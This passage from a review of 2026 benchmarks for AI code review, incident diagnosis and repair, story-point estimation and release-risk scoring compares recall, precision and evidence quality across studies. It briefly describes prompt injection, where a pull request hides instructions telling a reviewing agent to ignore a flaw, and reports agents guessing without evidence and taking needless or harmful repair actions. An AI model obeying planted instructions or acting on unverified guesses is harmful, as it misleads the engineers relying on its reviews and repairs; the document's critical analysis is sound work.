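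All of these bugs escaped the original review, so the figure to compare with CRBugBench is 64.2%, not 71.9%. The models are also older. The two strongest were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. They were given only the title, description and changed lines, and could not search the repository or run anything. In the better of the two set-ups, the model reread the change and revised its own review.

GPT-5-mini, which appears in both studies, found 33.7% of the bugs on CR-Bench-v2 and 33.4% of the post-merge bugs on CRBugBench. Judging by these scores, about 8 of the 38 percentage points between the two headline results come from including bugs that reviewers had already caught, and nearly all of the rest come from Opus 5 being a stronger agent. However, the close match may be partly luck, because differences between the tests may cancel out. On CRBugBench, GPT-5-mini could search the whole repository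 but only its top five findings counted, while on CR-Bench-v2 it could not search but all its comments counted.

CR-Bench-v2 also included one commercial product, Google's Gemini Code Assist, which found 8.1% of the bugs. On average, three model judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A team could not tell from the quality of those comments how many bugs the product had missed.

### False alarms

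*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the benchmark, measured precision as well as recall. Precision was between 3.2% and 5.1%, but the true figure is higher by an unknown amount, because each pull request has only one known bug and a comment about any other real bug counts against the tool. A broader measure counts every comment that a model judge considers useful. By this measure, GPT-5.2 made about five useful comments for each piece of noise in a single pass, but only two when told to look again for missed bugs. When GPT-5-mini was told to look again, it produced slightly more noise than useful comments.

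CR-Bench-v2 reports the opposite, that looking again raised the share of useful comments for every model. That share depends too much on the judge to settle the disagreement. One judge rated 97.5% of GPT-5-mini's comments useful, while another rated 41.7% of the same comments useful. Experienced developers also disagreed when three of them sorted 60 comments into bugs, valid suggestions and noise, with pairs agreeing on between 48% and 75% of the comments.

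Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCodeReview*, compare AI reviewers by F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On 200 pull requests with 1,505 expert-verified comments, their own agent scored 25.1%, and Claude Code with the same model scored 11.6%. An F1 score lies between precision and recall, so even the better agent had at least one of them at about 25% or lower. Li and colleagues limit which tools their agent can use and pass its comments through a separate filter, which checks them against only the changed lines and removes any that those lines contradict. Because they built the winning agent, an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

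A bigger gap in this evidence is that neither CRBugBench nor CR-Bench-v2 measures how often an agent reports bugs in sound code. Every pull request in both benchmarks contains a known bug, whereas most real pull requests probably don't contain a serious one. When defects are rare, the rate of false alarms on sound code largely determines whether an agent's warnings are worth reading.

### The case for ending human review

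*The End of Code Review* is a position paper with no new experiments. It claims that agents can meet every goal of review, from finding defects to spreading knowledge, at lower cost. It also claims that requiring people to approve AI-written code is a dead end. People are bad at spotting subtle errors in large amounts of plausible code, so they approve it without real scrutiny, and the queue still grows as agents write faster. Finally, it claims that mandatory review, which takes 10% to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, is no longer worth the time for routine changes.

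The proposal is less radical than its title suggests. Agents would approve incremental features, bug fixes, dependency updates and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible.

Its main evidence of what agents can do is SWE-bench, where it reports that the best agents now resolve more than 80% of tasks. But SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix a problem that has been described to it, while a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has described. OpenAI also stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after its own audit found that some tests rejected correct solutions and that models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests lower the scores and familiar problems raise them, so the scores are hard to correct. CR-Bench-v2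 takes its bugs from the same set. It doesn't use the tests, but Pereira and colleagues accept that familiarity could have inflated their results too.

CRBugBench is better evidence, and it supports part of the argument in *The End of Code Review*. Opus 5 found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had let through, and recall has risen quickly. Agents were also better than people at finding severe bugs. But of the 1,000 public bugs, Opus 5 alone found 719, and the original reviewers had caught another 102 that it missed. Whether losing those 102 by dropping human review is acceptable depends on what escaped bugs cost, as in the sign-off rule. *The End of Code Review* claims that human review is already no longer worthwhile, but gives no figures for its benefits or its costs.

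Some of its details are doubtful. It lists bug fixes among the changes that agents could approve alone, but Yang and colleagues found agents significantly more likely to miss a bug in these pull requests. To reduce missed defects, it proposes that several independent agents, perhaps built on different models, must agree before a change merges. Yang and colleagues tested merged findings rather than a vote, but the gains were small, and in the Selenium case every model would have agreed on the wrong answer. The paper also calls agent reviews deterministic, while Li and colleagues consider variation between runs one of the main weaknesses of current agents. Its source for the claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code dates from 2015, before such agents existed. The claim may still be right, but it needs evidence from people reviewing that kind of code.

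*The End of Code Review* acknowledges that someone who submits a pull request can hide instructions in the code that tell the reviewing agent to ignore a flaw, and that no complete defence against this exists. This is a strong reason not to let an agent alone approve changes from strangers, however high its recall on code without hidden instructions.

Neither group of benchmark authors proposes replacing human reviewers entirely. Pereira and colleagues say that agents should assist reviewers and not decide what merges. Yang and colleagues would let agents work unsupervised only on narrow, low-stakes changes, and want an accountable person to make the final decision on anything consequential. Their position on small, harmless changes is close to that of *The End of Code Review*. The main disagreement is over the many ordinary features and bug fixes that fall between trivial and high-stakes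 changes. For these, the measured miss rates support keeping a human reviewer, at least where an escaped bug would be expensive.

### What the answer keys leave out

A benchmark built from fixed bugs leaves out bugs that nobody found. Suppose a codebase has 100 known bugs and 50 undiscovered ones, and an agent finds 72 of the known bugs and 10 of the undiscovered ones. Its measured recall is 72%, but its true recall is 55%. The undiscovered bugs may well be harder to find, since agents do worse on bugs that got past the original reviewers. But agents may also be good at finding bugs that people never notice. To find out, someone would have to investigate each of the agents' unmatched findings.

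The benchmarks deliberately exclude design judgement. Yang and colleagues filtered out comments about style and refactoring to keep the scoring objective. Even among the remaining bugs, people were better than agents at catching those that affect maintainability. *The End of Code Review* argues that design belongs in design documents and separate architecture reviews, and that reviewers of individual changes mostly comment on surface matters anyway. That is partly fair, but nobody may know that the gift-card code duplicates the refund code until somebody has written it, and a design document approved a month earlier won't reveal the duplication.

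*The End of Code Review* proposes sharing knowledge through explanations that agents write when each change merges. It acknowledges that teams would lose informal conversation and suggests pair programming and mentoring to compensate. An agent may well write a clearer explanation than a busy colleague would, but the team learns nothing from it unless people read it. A fair test would be whether someone other than the author could repair the gift-card code six months later, with and without having reviewed it. None of these benchmarks can include such a test, because they run the agents without a team.

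## Benchmarks of AI incident diagnosis and repair

Unlike a review agent, which is given the code to judge, an incident agent starts with an alert and has to find its own evidence. A useful benchmark therefore has to test the agent's search as well as its answer. Ideally, it would also measure how often a proposed repair does harm, which is the quantity *d* when the sign-off rule is applied to incidents.

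### One diagnosis, query by query

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows several agents through the same failure in a demonstration online shop. Shoppers get errors from the cart, and the cart program's requests to an inventory program for stock levels are failing. The errors could come from a bug in the cart, a crash in the inventory program, a broken network between the two, or an inventory program that is running but unreachable.

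One agent could do little except run database queries on the shop's recorded metrics, logs and traces (records of the calls between programs). Using GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, it took 31 steps. It listed the available tables, counted failed calls by program and found that the cart was failing. It then searched the logs and found 1,291 lines in which the cart's connections to inventory were refused. Inventory's traffic, which it checked next, had fallen from about 1,450 requests a minute to 109 in the first 30 seconds of the fault, and then to none. After checking inventory's own logs and its place in the system, the agent correctly answered "inventory".

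That answer identifies the faulty component but doesn't explain the fault. The shop runs on Kubernetes, software that runs many copies of each program across a group of machines. A Kubernetes "service" forwards requests to the copies that carry certain labels, and the inventory service matched none. To confirm this, an agent would need to see that the service had no destinations, then compare the labels it was set to match with those on the running copies. A mismatch would explain the refused connections without any crash or network fault. Restarting the inventory program wouldn't fix the mismatch, so the repair would be to correct the labels or roll back the change that altered them.

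### From a name to a repair

Naming the faulty component, explaining the cause, proposing a repair and executing it are separate tasks, and benchmarks published in 2026 differ in how many of these steps they cover. Bi and colleagues score only whether the component is named correctly. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also requires the type of fault and checks what evidence the agent collected. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) requires models to write a cause and a mitigation. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lets agents change a running system.

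| Benchmark | Material | What the AI must produce | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | Recorded data from 90 staged failures | The faulty component | 88.9% correct |
| Wang and colleagues | Saved tool replies from 754 staged failures | The component and the type of fault | 78% and 68% correct on two systems, in the main comparison |
| Tran and colleagues | 950 real incident reports | A written cause and mitigation | 27% of causes and 39% of mitigations correct, in a hand-checked sample |
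| Tian and colleagues | A live system with about 60 faults per run | Grouped alerts, a diagnosis and an executed repair | 2.4% of faults repaired |

The falling percentages don't measure how much harder each task is, because the models, faults and time limits differ too.

### Simple agents against specialised ones

Researchers have built many specialised agents for root cause analysis, most of which make the language model follow a set procedure, such as fixed steps, assigned roles or votes. Bi and colleagues compared five of them with three simple set-ups: a single prompt containing selected evidence, the database-query agent, and OpenAI's Codex, which could write its own analysis code. On three mid-tier models, the simple set-ups ranked the right component first in 65% to 77% of cases. The specialised agents did so in 16% to 53% of cases, and statistical methods without a language model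 in 6% to 39%.

Stronger models did better still. Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88.9% at a high reasoning setting. The database-query agent with the same model was right in 85.6% of cases and answered in 45 seconds on average, so an engineer with five minutes to respond to an alert could have its answer before starting to investigate.

The shop failure suggests why fixed procedures can make diagnosis less accurate. FoA, a specialised agent that chooses among written procedures resembling runbooks, fell back on a general one that does not include reading the logs, and blamed the cart. Another specialised agent, mABC, inspects the calls that each program receives, so it could not detect a program that had stopped receiving any. However, FoA's designers meant it to be told the type of fault, and Bi and colleagues withheld this because it would give away the answer. They also rebuilt three of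 the five agents from published descriptions, and did not test whether removing the fixed steps from an agent would make it more accurate. FoA beat every simple set-up on one of their eight source datasets.

Giving agents runbooks as optional guidance has had mixed results. Wang and colleagues distilled procedures from successful investigations and gave them to three models. Average accuracy barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.71 on one system and from 0.58 to 0.60 on the other, and one model's accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.63 on the first. Giving the models three complete past investigations with similar symptoms raised the average to 0.79 on the first system but lowered it to 0.56 on the second. A person or program has to pick the relevant runbook or example before anyone knows the cause, and different causes can produce the same symptoms.

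Weaker models are also less consistent when given the same incident more than once. In three runs over the same 90 cases, Codex with GPT-6 Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76%. Bi and colleagues found that its answers to about a third of the cases were right in some runs and wrong in others, compared with 7% to 8% of cases for GPT-6.1 Sol. A team using a cheap model could run each diagnosis twice and call an engineer when the answers differ, although two matching answers can both be wrong.

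### Right answers without evidence

Comparing agents on live failures is difficult because the same fault can do more damage in one run than in the next. Wang and colleagues therefore test agents on recorded failures. They deliberately introduce a fault into a live system, confirm that it has taken effect, run 12 diagnostic tools on every relevant part of the system, and save the outputs. Each case has an average of about 600 saved outputs for Online Boutique, a demonstration shop made of 11 small programs, and 1,700 for Train Ticket, a demonstration booking system made of 41. When an agent later runs one of these tools, it receives the saved output, so all agents face the same failure but can choose what to inspect.

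An answer counts as correct only if it identifies both the right component and the right type of fault. On Online Boutique, the eleven models averaged a joint accuracy of 0.59, and the best, the open-weight GLM-5.1, reached 0.78. On Train Ticket, they averaged 0.49, and the best, GPT-5, reached 0.68. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about the limits of current models. Even GLM-5.1 improved to 0.86 on Online Boutique when it worked inside Codex and was allowed more tool calls.

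The more lasting result is that GPT-5 reached between 43% and 49% of its correct answers without establishing all the facts that the investigation required. For each case, annotators listed these facts, three on average, and the different ways to establish them. GPT-5 gave the right answer without establishing all of them in 33.1% of Online Boutique cases and 29.4% of Train Ticket cases.

Wang and colleagues read 100 such investigations by three models to check whether the list of required facts was too strict. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without checking what caused it. In 22, it had guessed from evidence that fitted several causes. Only five contained valid evidence that the annotators had overlooked.

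In one of their examples, a login program could not reach its database, and the agent correctly reported that the program had the wrong port number. The agent had seen that connections to the configured port, 34001, failed, but it had not looked up the port that the database actually used, 3306. A stopped database would also refuse connections, so an engineer asked to approve "correct the port number" would have to finish the investigation to know whether the port was at fault and what to change it to.

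GPT-5 was also much more likely to be right when it had collected all the required facts. The published shares imply that on Online Boutique its answer was correct in about 90% of the cases with complete evidence and about 54% of the others. On Train Ticket the figures were about 96% and 49%. An approver who sees only a confident conclusion cannot tell whether the evidence behind it was complete. Weaker models are less reliable even with complete evidence. Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, drew the wrong conclusion in about four in ten of the Online Boutique cases where it had all the required facts. The approver therefore has to check both that the evidence is complete and that the conclusion follows from it.

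### How wrong diagnoses go wrong

Wang and colleagues also read a selection of wrong diagnoses. Some agents blamed the component with the most obvious symptoms, or ignored the absence of expected data, such as logs from a crashed program. Others settled on the first plausible cause, or kept repeating queries after finding decisive evidence. On Train Ticket, agents often blamed the program that reported a database error instead of the database. A few tested a connection on the wrong port, saw it fail, and treated the failure as a symptom of the incident. Bi and colleagues cite another catalogue of such reasoning failures, *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), which covers both models prompted directly and models working as agents.

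An agent might also respond to a false alarm by explaining an incident that never happened, for instance one involving a routine restart. Neither Bi and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues could have detected this error, because all their cases contain a fault.

### Scores that reward restating the symptoms

Tran and colleagues collected 950 public reports of real incidents from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and the software company Atlassian, and removed sentences that gave away the cause or the repair. Models received each incident's title and a short summary, then wrote a probable cause and mitigation without access to logs or tools.

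The standard score for such answers measures how closely their wording or meaning resembles the engineers' account. In one incident, customers could not attach files to support requests because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes incoming traffic. The model's answer was that file uploads had failed, probably because of a problem with a "backend service, API, or database". This restates the symptom and guesses at the cause, yet it scored well. Engineers often write causes in the form "A happened because of B", so an answer that copies A from the summary shares many words with the right answer even if it gets B wrong. Similarity scores had the opposite problem in code review, where a correct comment in different words scored close to zero.

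Tran and colleagues then manually checked 375 causes and 375 mitigations predicted by three models. They judged 26.4% of the causes and 25.9% of the mitigations correct, and only seven of the 99 correct causes were precise. GPT-4.1 had scored about 80 to 82 out of 100 on semantic similarity, but only 34 of its 125 checked causes were correct.

These models are old, and a customer-facing summary often doesn't contain enough information to identify the cause, so in many cases the best possible answer may have been that the cause was unclear. The models named a cause in all but 16 of 375 cases and proposed a mitigation in all but six.

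### Repairs while other things are breaking

Tian and colleagues put agents in charge of live demonstration systems while about 60 faults arrived over an hour, with around six active at once. Every two minutes, the benchmark started the agent, showed it all the alerts so far and allowed it at most 110 seconds. The agent had to group alerts that belonged to the same failure, identify the component and the faulty item within it, and repair it by, for example, restarting a program, rolling back a release or deploying a patch. Each fault lasted four to twelve minutes before the benchmark removed it, and repairs made after that received no credit.

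Each of the three stages is worth a third of the credit for a fault, and a stage counts only if the agent has passed the ones before it. Keep-agent, which uses fixed rules to group alerts and a language model to diagnose them, scored highest of the ten methods, with 41.3 out of 100. A script with no language model, which responded to each kind of alert with a fixed action, came second with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. Only Keep-agent took any fault through all three stages, and it did so three times.

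Two faults in which a release pointed to a bad version of a program show how agents lost time. The remedy for both was a rollback. Keep-agent rolled back about three minutes after the fault began, and the program recovered. Anthropic's Claude Code also found the affected program, but it first tried two configuration changes that had no effect and a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. Its rollback came too late to take effect.

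Agents can repair more than one failure in forty under easier conditions. Tian and colleagues designed the load as a stress test, and neither of their models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, was among the most capable available. A simple agent that repaired 0.6% of faults in the full runs repaired 18% when a run had ten faults and 50% when it had five. Those shorter runs also left each fault in place until the end, so the agent had more time. Earlier in 2026, according to Tian and colleagues, the best agents repaired up to 78.5% of faults on SREGym, which presents them one at a time. Simultaneous faults and time limits probably explain much of the difference, but nobody has separated their effects.

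Tian and colleagues also compared the harm to users against a run with no intervention. In seven of the 19 combinations of method and model, harm was higher with the agent or script than without it, by 50% in the worst case. But one agent, ORBIT, never changed the system, and its runs still showed 1% and 7% less harm than the run with no intervention, so small differences are noise. A larger difference may be noise too, since another agent took only five actions in three runs and showed 24% more harm. The method is promising, but each comparison needs more than one run with no intervention.

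### Doing nothing, asking for help and rolling back

That comparison is the closest any of these benchmarks comes to testing whether an agent can tell when to leave a system alone. The main score barely tests this, because it penalizes a needless restart only if the restart breaks an explicit rule. In its runs with Kimi K2.5, Keep-agent took 69 actions, and 46% of them touched no component with an active fault.

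None of the four benchmarks rewards escalating an incident to an engineer. Bi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues give no credit for a missing answer, and Tran and colleagues class a refusal as incorrect. SRE-Marathon provides 19 tools, but none for calling an engineer. To get a high score, an agent should therefore always guess, but guessing is poor behaviour in a real incident.

A different scoring rule would change which agent looks best. Suppose a correct diagnosis earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and escalation scores zero. Over 100 Online Boutique incidents, GPT-5 would be right 68 times and wrong 32 times if it always answered, for a score of −28. If it answered only when it had collected all the required evidence and escalated the rest, it would be right about 35 times and wrong about four times, for a score of about 23. A real agent has no list of required evidence, so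 it could not follow this policy exactly. But a benchmark could reward agents that come close, whereas joint accuracy would give the cautious version about half the score of the version that always answers.

SRE-Marathon tests rollback, because some of its faults arrive as code or configuration changes that an agent can undo. But its repair score treats a rollback and a corrected patch as equally good, so it cannot show whether an agent would recognise that a rollback would also remove other people's bug fixes, the problem Papapanagiotou and colleagues raise.

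### How closely staged faults resemble real ones

Tian and colleagues took more care than most to choose realistic faults. They matched the mix of faults to one cloud provider's serious incidents from 2020 and 2021, in which code bugs accounted for 27%. They also wrote code faults that look like ordinary changes and pass the program's unit tests, as bugs that reach users usually do. Code defects make up only 13% of cases in Cloud-OpsBench, and just over half of its cases belong to categories that Wang and colleagues label easy, such as a program that fails to start and leaves a message explaining why.

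The mix of faults matters because accuracy varies widely between kinds. On Train Ticket, GPT-5 diagnosed 88% of easy faults, 89% of medium ones and none of the hard ones. A team whose incidents are mostly unexplained slowdowns should expect accuracy far below the overall 68%. However, the hard Train Ticket faults may be unrealistically opaque, because a testing tool slows the network or overloads a processor and leaves no clue as to why. A real slowdown usually has a cause an investigator could find, such as a recent change or a surge in traffic.

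In other respects, staged failures are too tidy. Wang and colleagues inject one fault at a time and give the agent a list of possible components and fault types. Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases and judged 348 eligible. They discarded 56 because they found no evidence of the fault in the data, and 69 because something else was already wrong or happened close by. These rules are sensible for a fair test, but on-call engineers still have to deal with such incidents and may need the most help with them.

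Tran and colleagues avoid staged faults but give the model nothing to investigate. Their answer key is also limited to what each company chose to publish. No benchmark here combines a real incident with a system that the agent can query, so evidence of how agents perform under those conditions has to come from teams that already use them.

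## Tests of AI estimates, schedules and release-risk scores

To plan software delivery, a team has to judge how large each task is, when a set of tasks will be finished, which tasks to do first, and whether a finished change is too risky to release now. Researchers can compare predicted sizes, dates and risks with what later happened, but they can't score priorities that way because the right order depends on what the organisation values.

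### How large is a task?

Deep-SE, a neural network that Choetkiertikul and colleagues published in 2018, predicts an item's story points from its title and description. In 2022, Fu and Tantithamthavorn published GPT2SP, which makes the same prediction using GPT-2, an early language model that they trained further on each project's past items. Both need many items with known points from the same project. Deep-SE did notably worse on projects outside its training data.

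Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models*, tested whether newer models need that training, using the Deep-SE dataset of 16 projects. One team, for example, gave 13 points to a new way of dividing up its planning board and 3 to a link that failed to select the right item. Four language models received only the text of each item and had to reply with a number.

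Shetty and colleagues then measured the correlation between the models' estimates and the teams' points, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 0.38 and Kimi K2 0.37, while an earlier model trained on 80% of the data averaged 0.32. Two small models, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reached only about 0.25, but all four models ranked items by size better than the earlier model did. Giving DeepSeek five examples from the same project, spread across the project's range of points, raised its correlation to 0.45, which still accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the teams' points.

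Asking the language models directly which of two tasks was larger did not work better than having them estimate each one, although people usually find the comparison easier. When Shetty and colleagues asked DeepSeek which of two items was larger, it was right 63% of the time, but its separate estimates put the pair in the right order 74% of the time.

The published rank correlations for Gemini with the spread-out examples are identical, on all 16 projects, to DeepSeek's with a different choice of examples, which is almost certainly a copying error. Shetty and colleagues ran no significance tests. They also did not check whether the models had seen some items and their points during training, which may have happened because the dataset has been public for years. However, the results may understate what current models can do, because the researchers limited replies to around 20 tokens (short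 pieces of text), which left little room for reasoning, and stronger models now exist.

A more basic problem is that these tests score models against the teams' own estimates, so a model that predicted the actual work better than the team did would lose marks for differing from the team's estimate. Benchmarks that score review agents against human comments have the same problem.

### From sizes to dates

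Correlation can also conceal large errors, because it ignores scale. Mean absolute error, the average distance between estimate and truth, does not. Suppose five tasks have true sizes of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 13 points:

| Estimates | Mean absolute error | Correlation | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True sizes: 1, 2, 3, 5, 13 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| Always 3 | 3.0 | Undefined | 15 |
| Model A: 2, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 18 |
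| Model B: 2, 4, 6, 10, 26 | 4.8 | 1 | 48 |

Model B has a perfect correlation but the worst error. A team that knew to halve every estimate could correct the error. Model A looks good on both measures, but it underestimates the largest task by eight points.

How much that matters depends on how the team organises the work, although the average error doesn't change. Suppose each person completes one point a day. If one person does all five tasks, Model A predicts 18 days and the work takes 24. If five people take one task each, Model A predicts that they will all finish by day 5, but the largest task takes until day 13.

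Errors on individual tasks can also partly cancel out in a total. If a model's errors on 25 tasks are independent and each has a standard deviation of three points, the error in the total has a standard deviation of only 15 points. But if the model underestimates every task by three points, the total is 75 points too low. A model that is mediocre on single tasks could still give a useful forecast for a whole quarter, provided it doesn't consistently underestimate.

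Teams usually estimate a delivery date by dividing the total story points by the number they have recently completed each week. This works only if points track time reasonably well on that team. Shetty and colleagues measured agreement with the team's story points, so their results are no evidence that a model can predict delivery dates. A proper test would compare the model's forecast, recorded at the start, with the day the work was finished.

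Size estimates also affect priorities. Suppose the online shop's product manager values gift cards at 26 on an internal scale and a faster search page at 9, and orders work by value per point. If gift cards really take 13 points and search takes three, search should go first, at three per point against two. A model that estimates gift cards at five points would reverse the order. Researchers can score that mistake, but not the 26 and the 9, because those express what the shop wants.

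### When people see the estimate first

An estimate can also influence the people meant to check it. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number already seen. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of earlier studies, describes project managers who anchor on low initial estimates. They overestimate the team's productivity, developers feel pressure to catch up, and the project exceeds its budget and schedule.

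Anchoring can sometimes help. *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018) cites several studies in which irrelevant or misleading numbers swayed software professionals. But it points out that if a competent project leader expects a task to take ten hours, starting from that figure saves effort and may improve the estimate. By that reasoning, an AI estimate is worth anchoring on only if it is accurate, and the correlations that Shetty and colleagues found give little reason to anchor on one.

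Many teams already guard against anchoring by using planning poker, in which each person chooses an estimate privately before anyone reveals theirs. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020) explains that this prevents people from anchoring on their colleagues' numbers. A team could also hide the AI's estimate until everyone has chosen. This would keep the team's records useful too, because if people copy the AI's number into the plan, a later comparison between the AI and "the team's estimates" will make the AI look more accurate than it is.

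None of these three works covers estimates produced by AI, and direct evidence on them appears to be thin. People might give a model's number more or less weight than a colleague's. AI-written status summaries could cause a different problem from anchoring if they leave out a risk. A manager who relied on a summary that didn't mention the tax expert's upcoming leave, and so didn't plan for it, would be making an error of omission.

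### Which changes will cause an incident?

Companies often assess a change's risk by asking the person requesting it. According to *SENTRY* (2026), many major incidents come from changes that had been assessed as low risk, and the usual questionnaire rewards people who know how to get a low score. The requester may also be unaware of recent incidents or of other programs that depend on the one being changed. *SENTRY* proposes replacing this method with a system that uses a machine learning model, and one of the model's inputs summarises how similar past changes turned out. *Learning from Change* (2026) also predicts incidents from past changes, but for financial IT, where regulation favours models that people can interpret.

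Meta has published detailed test results for its diff risk score, which estimates how likely a diff (Meta's name for a pull request) is to cause a severe incident that affects users. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of calculating the score. One was logistic regression, a standard statistical method, applied to about a dozen facts such as the number of files changed, whether those files had caused incidents before, and the author's experience. The other was a language model trained on past changes, each labelled with whether it had caused an incident. The model takes a change's title, test plan and code as input, and the score is the probability it assigns to the "incident" label.

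The researchers trained the models on changes up to May 2023 and tested them on 181,052 changes from July to October, of which 305 caused incidents. Testing on later changes matters because a model in real use has no data from the future.

| Riskiest changes held back | Incidents caught by regression | Incidents caught by language model | Changes held per incident caught (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|
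| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 113 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 140 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 335 |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. Holding 5%, 10% or 50% of changes at random would catch the same percentage of incidents, so both methods are far better than chance. But even when only 5% of changes are held, about 112 of every 113 held changes would have caused no incident. The language model's advantage nearly disappears when Meta holds half of all changes, as it did in periods of very high use such as Black Friday.

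The cost of catching each additional incident rises steeply as more changes are held. If each held change costs $200 in delay and extra checking, holding the riskiest 10% costs about $28,000 per incident caught. Raising the share from 10% to 50% would hold another 72,000 changes and catch another 141 incidents, at about $103,000 each. That may be worthwhile on the busiest shopping day of the year but wasteful in an ordinary week.

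The model also worked in a second part of Meta whose changes were not in its training data. It caught 39.4% of incidents there when holding 10% of changes, compared with 26.3% for that organisation's own regression model. This is better evidence of transfer between teams than the story-point studies provide, although both organisations are in the same company and share its tools and review habits.

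Abreu and colleagues' figures are an upper limit on how many incidents a hold would prevent, because they count an incident as "caught" if the model would have held the change that caused it. A developer could wait until Monday and release the same code. The incident would still happen, though more engineers would be at work to deal with it.

### Asking a general-purpose model

Amazon's Prime Video blocks all releases during major live broadcasts, although only about 5% of its changes lead to a reported incident. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, tested whether they could identify those changes from the code alone. They collected 149 changes that, according to incident reports, had caused a failure and 2,831 that had not.

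In the study's best method, a language model measures features of the code, such as how deeply its conditions are nested, other tools count style violations, and XGBoost, a conventional machine learning model, makes the prediction. In another method, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes the prediction from the same features, the code and six labelled examples. Recall was almost the same, at 78.8% for XGBoost and 77.9% for Claude, but XGBoost's precision was 92.6% and Claude's was 15.7%. Over the whole dataset, XGBoost would raise about nine false alarms and Claude more than 600.

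XGBoost's results look too good. It caught 79% of the harmful changes by flagging about 4% of all changes, while Meta's model caught 26% by holding back 5%. Kurup and colleagues split their data at random instead of by date, so XGBoost could be trained on changes made after the ones it was tested on. The 149 harmful changes also seem to come from only about 100 code reviews, so closely related changes may have been in both the training and the test data. Kurup and colleagues describe the same scores in one place as results on held-out data from 2024, but say elsewhere that testing by date is future work. Their system had not yet been deployed.

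XGBoost's precision would drop to about 29% at Meta's lower rate of about one incident in 600 changes, even if its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same.

Two findings are more likely to last. The first is that measures of the code's structure predicted risk much better than the number of lines and files changed. XGBoost had an F1 score of 81% using only the structural measures and 57% using only the size of the change. The second is that a language model needs to learn from an organisation's own incidents. Abreu and colleagues found this too. Before they trained their language models on Meta's incidents, the models caught fewer incidents than the regression did. A model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which dates from 2025, might give better verdicts, but it would still lack a record of which parts of Prime Video had failed before.

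### What happened when Meta used the score

Meta first used the score to relax its code freezes, periods when engineers could not release changes. Meta (2025) says on its engineering blog that during one major event in 2024 it released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with "minimal production impact", but it doesn't give the number of incidents. At the rates in Abreu and colleagues' test data, 10,000 average changes would cause about 17 severe incidents, and 10,000 from the safer half about four. Either number might count as minimal at Meta's size, so the claim is hard to assess.

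Developers can't tell from a risk score alone what to fix. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that highlights the parts of a change that most influenced the model's attention, a set of internal weights on its input. The test used changes that had caused real outages. In 53.85% of cases, two highlighted blocks of code covered the lines that experts blamed, and the developer had to read 26.28% of the changed lines on average. This narrows the search, but a reviewer who read only the highlighted blocks would miss the fault almost half the time. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the highlights reveal the model's reasoning.

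*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Meta covering more than 15,000 changes in the riskiest 5%. For a random subset, the system added a recommended reviewer and warned the author if they tried to release the change without an expert's approval. Authors could bypass the warning by giving a reason. On these changes, reviewers commented more, authors revised more, and the share whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%. Reviewing took only 0.45% longer.

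A lower risk score does not necessarily mean fewer incidents. The model uses the author's test plan, and Meta's tool sometimes advises authors to write a fuller one, so an author could lower the score with a better description without fixing the bug. Incidents are also too rare for a trial of this size to detect a modest reduction. At the rate in Abreu and colleagues' data, 15,000 such changes would cause about 130 incidents across both groups, so only a reduction of roughly a third or more would be distinguishable from chance.

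### Using a low score to skip review

Meta now also uses the score to decide which changes need no human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR, which excludes sensitive code, checks the risk score, has a review agent read the change, and releases the change if every check passes. By default, a human-written change qualifies only if its score is among the lowest 5%. For automated sources with a good safety record, the limit can be the lowest 50%.

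RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them. Engineers later reversed RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. In Abreu and colleagues' data, the safer half of changes caused incidents at about an eighth of the rate of the riskier half. RADAR's other filters, which favour work such as deleting unused code, could explain much of the remaining gap. The one-fiftieth figure also includes about 200,000 changes that RADAR reviewed but didn't release. If all the incidents came from released changes, their incident rate would be nearer one-thirtieth of the rate for other changes.

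Meta relaxed the score limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this did not make releases less safe, but they report a single incident rate for all 535,290 changes and do not compare the periods before and after. In Abreu and colleagues' data, the safest half of changes still contained 11.5% of the incidents.

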